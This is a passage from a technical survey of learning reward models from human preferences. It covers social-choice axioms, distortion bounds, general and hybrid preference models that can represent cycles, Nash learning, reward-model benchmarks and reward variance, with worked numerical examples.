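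| Majority verdicts | Linear | All pairs | Can fail | Holds |
| Majority verdicts | One per response | All pairs | Holds | Holds |
| Leximax Copeland rule | Linear | All pairs | Holds | Holds |

Majority verdicts discard the size of each majority, which conflicts with another property that Xiao and colleagues want. They argue that if 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy should produce it 60% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit preserves that proportion, but with majority verdicts the predicted share approaches 100%.

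### How much average utility a fitted reward can lose

The axioms do not measure how much utility people lose when one is violated. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best achievable policy and that of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is ever lost, while a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

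They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own utilities, multiplied by a number $k$. The larger $k$ is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. Even without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least

$$(1-o(1))\,k$$

where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $k$ grows. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $k$ or be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on predicted preferences between responses instead of scalar rewards, achieves about $k/2$, the best guarantee that any method can offer.

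The response that wins more votes can have much lower average utility. Let $k$ be 10 and suppose utilities range from 0 to 1. For 5% of users, response A has utility 1 and response B has utility 0. For the other 95%, A has utility 0 and B has utility 0.011. The average utility is 0.050 for A and about 0.010 for B. The first group almost always votes for A, but the second group votes for B slightly more often than for A, so B wins 50.1% of all votes. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives B, and users get about a fifth of the utility that A would have provided.

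The distortion bounds show how large the loss can be in cases like the earlier Pell Grant example. They describe the worst case, so a typical group of users may lose much less. The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more reliable. When $k$ is large, even a tiny preference produces a clear lean in someone's votes, so a majority with almost nothing at stake can outvote a minority with a lot at stake.

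*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda rule still violates key axioms when the objective includes a restriction that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Tests on real preferences

Most of this work consists of theorems. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical and not meant to outperform existing methods, and Xiao and colleagues call their paper primarily a theoretical study. Nasipuri and colleagues test the axioms on real preferences, using labels from individual annotators, but their rewards are linear functions of fixed features rather than fully trained neural networks.

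They drop the assumption that some linear reward can satisfy the axioms, and ask how far the reward would have to depart from linearity. Their method adds a separate correction $\varepsilon_c$ to the reward of each response $c$:

$$r(c)=\theta\cdot x_c+\varepsilon_c$$

Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can never rank the middle response first. With a weight of 1, adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle response changes the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle response ranks first. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms by a chosen margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the program first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but keeps every unanimous preference.

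A correction applies only to a response that annotators have already judged, so it cannot help score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and then use only the linear part. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, this reward had 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. A reduction is unsurprising, because the method penalises those violations directly and the Bradley-Terry loss does not.

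The same kind of count would be informative for a fully trained reward model. A researcher could ask several people to rank the same responses to each prompt, then count how often the model reverses a preference they all share. Because a few people can agree by chance, the researcher would also need to measure how often an independent group of annotators reverses those shared preferences, for comparison.

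## Preference models that can represent cycles

Even a rule that satisfies every axiom puts the responses in a single order. When the majorities form a cycle, that order must contradict at least one majority. A general preference model can match every majority because it predicts the preference between two responses without scoring either one. However, developers who use one may have no best response to train towards.

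### Reading both responses together

The most direct general preference model is a pairwise model, which reads both responses together. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used one for summaries. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes the method as prompting a language model to say whether summary 1 or summary 2 is better, then using the raw score of one chosen token as the log-odds.

A language model processes text from left to right, so how it processes the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training reduces the resulting bias, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* the predictions remain highly asymmetric. An antisymmetric head removes the bias but requires processing each pair twice. Comparing every pair among 5 responses then takes 20 passes, and among 100 responses it takes 9,900. A scalar reward model needs only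 5 and 100 passes, because it processes each response once.

### One vector per response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a cheaper design, the general preference embedding model (GPM). It reads each response once, as a scalar reward model does, but produces a vector instead of a number. If response $i$ has the vector $(a_i,b_i)$, the predicted log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j$$

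This product is skew-symmetric: swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes its sign, so the order of presentation has no effect. For a longer vector, made up of several two-number blocks, the model applies the formula to each block and adds the results.

If every vector has the form $(r,1)$, the formula gives $r_i-r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. To represent a cycle, the vectors have to point in different directions. With lengths $L_i$ and angles $\theta_i$, the formula becomes

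$$s(i\succ j)=L_iL_j\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

so a response beats whatever lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Rock, paper and scissors fit on a circle, a third of a turn apart. These vectors reproduce the cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (0.895, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.447, 0.775) |
| C | 240° | (−0.447, −0.775) |

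For A over B, the formula gives $0.895\times0.775-0\times(-0.447)=0.69$, the log-odds of a two-thirds majority. The result is the same for B over C and for C over A.

One block can match any log-odds among three responses. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.41) and (0, 0.41) reproduce the 60% table exactly, which no scalar reward can do. Larger sets may need more blocks. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors of $2k$ numbers can represent any preferences among $2k$ responses.

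This flexibility makes the model easier to overfit. For ten responses, one block has 17 free parameters (20 numbers, minus 3 degrees of freedom that don't affect the predictions), while a scalar reward has 9. With $N$ votes, the extra 8 add about $4/N$ nats to the loss on new votes. If the contradictions were as small as those in the Chatbot Arena votes, even a GPM that captured all of them would need about 4,400 votes on those ten responses to predict as well as a scalar model.

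### What GPM achieved on its own

GPM's developers tested it on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They took three responses and compared each pair on a different criterion, so that the winners formed a loop. GPM predicted all the preferences correctly in four such datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model could have scored at most 67%, though the paper likens its result to random guessing. The test also reused the training data, with different comparison pairs. It shows that GPM can learn constructed cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain them.

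On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, GPM built on Gemma-2B-it scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.9%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later retrained both in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their Bradley-Terry model reached 79.8% and their best GPM 81.0%, so most of the original gap came from a weak baseline.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used AlpacaEval to compare policies trained with GPM to policies trained on Bradley-Terry rewards in four settings. After three rounds of training, the GPM policies had higher raw win rates in all four, by 0.7 to about 4 points, but their answers were 17% to 65% longer. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, the GPM policies were 1.4 to 4.5 points below the Bradley-Terry policies. The paper bases its claim of improvement on the raw win rates.

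### The hybrid model and its dominance argument

Huang and colleagues add an ordinary reward to the vector product. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model predicts the log-odds as

$$s(i\succ j)=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

where $W$ is skew-symmetric. One language model computes both parts. It limits the reward to a fixed range, scales every vector to length 1, and uses the prompt to decide how much weight the vector term gets.

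Huang and colleagues argue that GPM needs the extra reward because it cannot always represent a dominant response. Suppose D beats every member of a cycle. GPM cannot represent this with one block, because everything that D beats lies within half a turn of it, and responses that all lie within half a turn form an ordinary ranking, not a cycle. They give an example in which two blocks are enough. But they also claim that for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle for which GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member.

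Their proof does not establish that claim, because it varies only D's vector. It places the members of a cycle evenly around a circle, repeats each member's coordinates in every block, and shows that no vector for D beats them all. Other vectors for the cycle's members produce the same preferences among them and allow D to beat them all. For example, one can put the whole circle in a single block, suitably scaled, and give all the members the same point in another block. Huang and colleagues use this arrangement in their own two-block example, and it works for a cycle of any length.

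In general, one extra block holding the pair (reward, 1) is enough. Here D joins the two-thirds cycle and beats each of its members 80% of the time:

| Response | First block | Second block: (reward, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.895, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (−0.447, 0.775) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−0.447, −0.775) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, 0) | (1.39, 1) |

In comparisons among A, B and C, the second block contributes zero, so the cycle remains. In comparisons with D, the first block contributes zero and the second gives 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% win rate for D. In practice, GPM scales the vectors to length 1, which changes the sizes of the log-odds but not their signs, so D still beats the other three.

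Any fixed number of blocks is too few for some sets of preferences, but adding one block always lets the model represent a dominant response. The hybrid model in effect adds such a block. Huang and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a GPM whose vectors also contain the reward and a constant, so a hybrid with two-number vectors should be compared with a two-block GPM.

Their experiment on synthetic data fits this reading. It used cycles of three responses plus a fourth that beat them all. The one-block GPM failed to learn the cycle. The two-block GPM and the hybrid both learned the dominant response first and then the cycle, but the hybrid was faster and ended with higher accuracy. An explicit reward may therefore make such preferences easier to learn, even though a GPM of the right size can also represent them.

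### Where the hybrid's gains come from

Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2. The averages below cover six domains, including Ties, which contains questions with several equally good answers.

| Model | Gemma-2B: average | Gemma-2B: Ties | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
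| GPM, one block | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| GPM, two blocks | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid, one block and a reward | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |
| Hybrid, two blocks and a reward | 57.12 | 39.22 | 70.67 | 74.51 |

The best hybrid beats the best baseline by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. These gains are unlikely to come from representing cycles, because the benchmark's answer key has no cycles. A scalar model could get a perfect score by giving all the correct answers one reward and all the incorrect ones a lower reward.

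The Ties domain explains only part of the gain. With Gemma, the hybrid leads by 1.97 points in that domain, which adds 0.33 to the average. The percentages imply that the domain has 102 questions, so the lead is two questions. More of the gain came from Factuality and from Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic. The maths score fell.

Extra parameters are not a convincing explanation either. The additional outputs add very few parameters to a language model that already has two billion. The two-block GPM also scored lower than the best hybrid, even though it produces four numbers per response and the hybrid produces three.

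Chance could account for much of the difference. Given the number of questions in each domain, every average has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the error, but Huang and colleagues report only one score per configuration, so the variation between training runs is unknown. When they removed parts of the hybrid that should help in theory, the average changed by anywhere from −1.14 to +0.58 points. The best Llama result, 71.25, came from a two-block hybrid without the unit-length constraint.

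The vector term may also be adding a second reward. It is purely cyclic only if the vectors for the responses to a prompt average to zero. Write each vector as $v_i=m+u_i$, where $m$ is the average. Then

$$v_i^{\top}Wv_j=u_i^{\top}Wu_j+\big(u_i^{\top}Wm-u_j^{\top}Wm\big)$$

and the part in brackets is a difference between two single numbers, just like a difference in reward. In the one-block hybrid built on Gemma, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, where the maximum is 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector term may therefore contain some transitive signal. Scoring the benchmark with only the scalar parts of a trained hybrid would show whether the cyclic remainder contributes anything.

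### Training a policy with the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues then used the same preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with self-play preference optimization (SPPO). In each round, the policy writes five responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the policy more likely to produce those with high estimated win rates. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that, in round $t$, multiplies the reward difference by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the vector term by $1-1/\sqrt t$.

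The table gives win rates after three rounds. Those for AlpacaEval are length-controlled. Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval (Gemma-based) | Arena-Hard (Gemma-based) | AlpacaEval (Llama-based) | Arena-Hard (Llama-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13 | 29.9 | 33.13 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
| GPM | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
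| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

The gains over Bradley-Terry are larger when the preference models are built on Gemma (4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard) than when they are built on Llama (1.3 and 1.0). On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations scored out of 10, the policy trained with the Llama-based hybrid and changing weights fell from 8.07 to 7.86. Language models judged all three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs.

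The changing weights provide evidence about the role of cycles. In the first round, the multiplier on the vector term is $1-1=0$, so the policy trains only on the reward difference, doubled. This scalar signal beat every other method in that round on AlpacaEval. With Gemma-based models it scored 40.33%, against 39.72% for the full hybrid and 37.35% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-based models the scores were 39.84%, 38.58% and 38.85%, in the same order. On Arena-Hard, the full hybrid beat the scalar signal by 2.6 points with Gemma but trailed it by 0.3 with Llama.

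By the third round, the vector term's weight is still only 0.42, against 1.58 for the reward. Reversing the schedule, so that the vector term dominates early, lowered the final AlpacaEval score from 41.90% to 38.66%. Huang and colleagues do not report a control run with the vector term switched off in all three rounds, so the improvement could come from a better scalar reward, or simply from doubling that reward.

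### A policy that no other policy beats

If preferences really do form a cycle, "produce the response people like best" has no meaning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a different goal for language models. Take two policies, draw a response from each, and ask a randomly chosen annotator which is better. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that the response from $\pi$ wins. The goal is a policy $\pi^*$ such that

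$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the annotator's vote. Both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the learning problem to earlier theoretical work, where the solution is also called a von Neumann winner.

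When one response beats each of the others by a majority, always giving that response is an equilibrium. For the five annotators in the Borda count example, the equilibrium policy always gives A, although a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Nash learning follows the majority here and likewise does not account for how much the minority loses.

For the two-thirds cycle, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against policies that always give the same response are

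$$\text{against A: }\tfrac12+\tfrac{c-b}{6},\qquad \text{against B: }\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-c}{6},\qquad \text{against C: }\tfrac12+\tfrac{b-a}{6}$$

Each of these win rates must be at least one half, so $c\ge b$, $a\ge c$ and $b\ge a$. All three hold only if $a=b=c$, so the equilibrium is an even mixture, which wins exactly half the time against anything. A policy that always gives one response loses two-thirds of the time to the response that beats it.

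The shares in such a mixture do not measure quality. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium strategy plays C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, even though A has the most total wins and would rank first in a Bradley-Terry fit. C's share is large because only B beats it, and a small share of A is enough to make B a bad choice for an opponent.

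### Finding the equilibrium

The method also penalises distance from a reference policy $\mu$, as ordinary RLHF does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the policy itself. Suppose the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and the preferences form the two-thirds cycle. With $\tau$ at 0.1, solving the equation gives 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. C gains the most because it beats the common response A. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 brings the shares to 34%, 29% and 37%, close to the even mixture.

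Getting there is harder than maximising a reward, because the win rates change whenever the policy does. If the policy gives A 80% of the time, C has a win rate of 62% and becomes more common, which in turn makes B attractive. The simplest self-play update, with step size $\eta$ and no penalty, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

On the two-thirds cycle, this update never brings the policy closer to the even mixture. The divergence of the mixture from the policy changes in each round by

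$$\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}\big]-\frac{\eta}{2}$$

This change cannot be negative, because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The policy circles the mixture and gradually moves away from it.

The average of all the policies produced during training does converge, and guarantees for this kind of self-play usually concern that average. But developers would rather use the last policy, because, as *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out, deploying an average of many language models takes enormous storage and computation.

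*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* solves this in theory with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which improves the policy at each step against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The 2025 paper proves fast convergence without a penalty when some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability. The two-thirds cycle meets this condition, but a language model is very unlikely to, because every response, even gibberish, would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

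Another difficulty is that a policy learns only about responses it tries. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning by standard iterative methods can become exponentially harder as $1/\tau$ grows. Its proposed method explores deliberately, which removes this exponential dependence.

### Nash training without cycles

A Nash method can perform well for reasons unrelated to cycles. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version of Nash learning won 59.8% of summarisation comparisons against a model trained by RLHF. The Nash version could have won because its preference model represented cycles, because reading both summaries together made that model more accurate, or because the training algorithm was better.

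In the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, each response has a single rating, so the training pairs for a prompt can never form a cycle. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The policy writes several responses, GPT-4o rates them and a response of its own, and the policy trains by DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%. Removing GPT-4o's own responses, or some other parts of the procedure, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o also judged the results, and every result comes from a single run.

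Tsai and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee of reaching an equilibrium does not apply to this practical version. Its success is evidence for collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's own responses and including a strong teacher's answers, but it provides little evidence on whether dropping the scalar reward helps.

### Random answers and mistaken votes

In the two-thirds cycle, an even mixture satisfies people no more on average than always giving A. If the policy always gives A, one group of annotators gets its first choice, another its second and the last its third. Under the mixture, every group gets each of these a third of the time. That is fairer between groups, but whichever answer the policy gives, two-thirds of people would still prefer another one. Random variation may be harmless for poems, but it is harder to defend when two people ask the same medical question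 and get conflicting advice.

A general preference model can also fit sampling error as if it were a real preference. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each over 100 votes, and 60% of people prefer A to C. If only three people have compared A with C, there is a 35% chance that at least two of them choose C. When exactly two do, a model that reproduces the observed votes contains a cycle, and its equilibrium policy gives C, the worst response, 41% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same votes ranks A first. It predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, which is far above the true 60%, but the policy still learns to give A.

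A trained GPM pools information across similar responses, so three votes would rarely have this much influence. But its extra freedom still makes it more sensitive than a scalar model to pairs with few votes.

The scalar model does worse than a general preference model when the majorities are right but uneven attention distorts their sizes. In Xing's example, the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks B first, while a general preference model that matched the votes would lead to a policy that always gives A.

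## Choosing between reward models by fit and by consistency

Developers who train both a scalar reward model and a general preference model seldom know whether sparse votes or uneven attention is the bigger problem. They usually keep the model that predicts held-out votes better, scores higher on a benchmark or leads to a better policy. These criteria often lead to different choices, and none directly tests whether the votes fit a single reward.

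### Accuracy and likelihood on held-out votes

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. Held-out likelihood uses the cross-entropy loss on the same comparisons, so it also depends on the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but greatly increases the loss if the original gaps were right.

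Accuracy misses many violations of consistency for the same reason. In the 60% table, a scalar reward model and a general preference model both predict 60% of the votes correctly, but only the general model matches all three win rates. Two models can differ in accuracy only if they rank at least one pair differently.

Accuracy also has a ceiling that varies between datasets. Suppose votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the true reward differences between paired responses have a normal distribution centred on zero. A reward model that assigned every response its true reward would correctly predict 67.5% of single votes if the standard deviation of the differences were 1, and 77.8% if it were 2. An accuracy of 67% could therefore be close to the ceiling on one dataset and well below it on another.

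### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers who want to use an existing reward model usually start with its benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average across domains. The answer key comes mostly from correctness checks, such as programs that test whether a response followed a precise instruction, and less from people's preferences.

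Benchmark scores become unreliable when test data leaks into training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models on four benchmarks and reports a second average that excludes the original RewardBench because of known contamination. In that comparison, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest RewardBench score, 93.8, but the lowest average on the other three, 57.8.

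### How well a benchmark predicts the policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. In the first test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice mattered less.

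The second test used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Before this training, the language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
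| Three made bad on purpose, with reversed labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five that do not match the policy | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

These scores have a correlation of 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. Among the nine matching models it is −0.26, but their policies differ so little that this figure means almost nothing. A benchmark like this can identify a reward model that will ruin training but can't rank the decent ones.

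Three of the five mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from the same model as the policy but learned from comparisons on different prompts. The highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark was also the best of the 17 at picking among 16 answers, yet the policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own starting model rather than download the reward model itself. The evidence comes from one starting policy and five mismatched reward models, though the gap remained when they repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty.

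*RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger gains when used to pick among sampled answers to coding and maths problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that top reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training. In the 2026 experiments by Huang and colleagues, a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama scored 14 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one built on Gemma, but the policies trained on them differed by less than 3 points on each of two chat benchmarks.

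### Accurate rewards that barely vary

An accurate reward model can also fail because its scores hardly differ. PPO and similar methods make a response more likely when its reward is above the average for the policy's own responses. If the responses that the policy usually writes all have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance

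$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy $\pi$ to the prompt $x$.

Suppose the policy writes responses A and B equally often and almost never writes C, and the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, which ranks every pair correctly. A second scores them 1, −1 and 0, which reverses B and C. The gap between A and B is 0.02 in the first model and 2 in the second. In the simplest setting, with one adjustable parameter per response and no penalty, the policy shifts from B to A at a speed proportional to this gap. The first model therefore trains the policy 100 times more slowly, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

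Razin and colleagues prove a general version. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the reward model or by the true reward, is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and they show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly later. They then prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow compared with another whose accuracy is at most $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. That is the accuracy of a reward model that correctly puts the best response first and reverses every other pair.

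This second theorem assumes a separate parameter for every response, and both theorems assume exact gradients. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some of them, training on a learned reward with higher variance led to a better policy than training on the true reward.

Scaling up all rewards raises their variance but adds no information, so reward models have to be on a common scale before their variances can be compared. It then matters whether a reward model gives different scores to the responses the policy often writes or only to rare ones. This can differ between policies, which might help explain the failures of the mismatched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. A researcher could check this by measuring the variance of each reward model's scores on Tulu's own responses.

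Contradictory votes can also leave the policy with no reward signal from a prompt. For example, the scalar rewards that best fit the two-thirds cycle are all equal, so their variance is zero.

### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues' case for replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier rests on order alone. The learned reward $\hat r$ only has to rank responses as the true reward $r$ does:

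$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0\quad\text{for any two responses}$$

This is enough for picking the best of several sampled responses, but perhaps not for training a policy.

To train the classifier, Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss. The classifier predicts the label from the embedding of a single response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. If it labels both responses correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the sum of the error rates on winners and losers. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees.

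The comparison used simulated annotators, with an existing reward model supplying the true rewards. An annotator preferred the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward between the two responses and $\beta$ sets the annotator's reliability. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong, depending on $\beta$. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the responses from six language models. Each learned reward model then selected its highest-scoring response out of 500, and the existing model scored that response.

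The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, and this held when Sun and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Real labels are probably noisier than that, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons.

But the simulated votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with rescaled rewards, so any cycles in the votes arise by chance. The result shows that classifiers can learn more from noisy labels, but it does not show that they handle inconsistent labels better. In Xing's example of uneven attention, A is best but the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 64% and C 26%. A classifier converts these shares to rewards of 0.40, 0.58 and −1.05,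 so it also puts B first.

A classifier also depends more than a Bradley-Terry model on how annotators' pairs were chosen. Suppose four responses P, Q, R and S have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare only P with Q, R with S, and P with S. Q wins 27% of its comparisons and R wins 73%, so the classifier ranks R above Q. A Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each response recovers the right order because it accounts for Q having faced the best response and R the worst. Pairing responses at random removes this problem for the classifier.

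### Two explanations of the same votes

Better prediction cannot settle the choice when several rewards predict the votes equally well. Xing's model of attention and defaults allows two opposite explanations of the same three win rates. Both assume full attention on every pair, so the log-odds are simply the reward gap plus the default:

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | First explanation: reward gap + default | Second explanation: reward gap + default |
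|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 | −0.4 + 0.8 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 | −0.4 + 0.8 |
| A over C | 69% | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0 | −0.8 + 1.6 |

In the first explanation, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and annotators choose according to them. In the second, the true rewards are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, but annotators favor confident, well-formatted answers, which adds 1.6 to A's apparent reward and 0.8 to B's. For example, C might be a plain, correct answer and A a polished, wrong one. Both explanations assign the same probability to every vote, so they have the same accuracy and likelihood on any number of held-out votes. A consistency test can't distinguish them either, because the cycle sum is $0.4+0.4-0.8=0$ in both.

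Uneven attention alone creates a milder ambiguity. Rewards of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C explain the same table if annotators give the comparison of A with B seven times as much attention as the comparison of B with C. The order stays the same, but A is barely better than B. The Bradley-Terry model gives a unique answer only because it assumes equal attention and no misleading defaults.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to act when the data leave several rewards possible. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and proceed as if it were the true one. Their alternative is to choose the option $x$ that has the smallest loss in the worst case:

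$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x)$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and $L(r,x)$ is what the developer loses by choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. If the two explanations in the table are the only candidates, always giving A loses nothing under the first and 0.8 under the second. Always giving C loses 0.8 under the first and nothing under the second. Always giving B loses 0.4 under either, which is the smallest guarantee possible, so the cautious choice is a response that neither explanation ranks first.

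Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for a given purpose. If the loss is small, the developer can stop collecting data even though the reward is not fully known. But if attention and defaults can take any value, every reward is possible and the guarantee is useless. The developer then has to rule out some explanations by measuring something other than votes.

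### Summed reward or regret

An earlier example from robotics and games shows how researchers can compare two preference models on several grounds. Annotators in this setting compare short segments of behaviour, as they did in the work of Christiano and colleagues. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge instead how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. When actions have predictable results,

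$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{summed reward}+V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose an agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two segments start 5 steps away from it:

| Segment | Distance at end | Summed reward | $V^*$ at start | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
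| Two steps away from it | 7 | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

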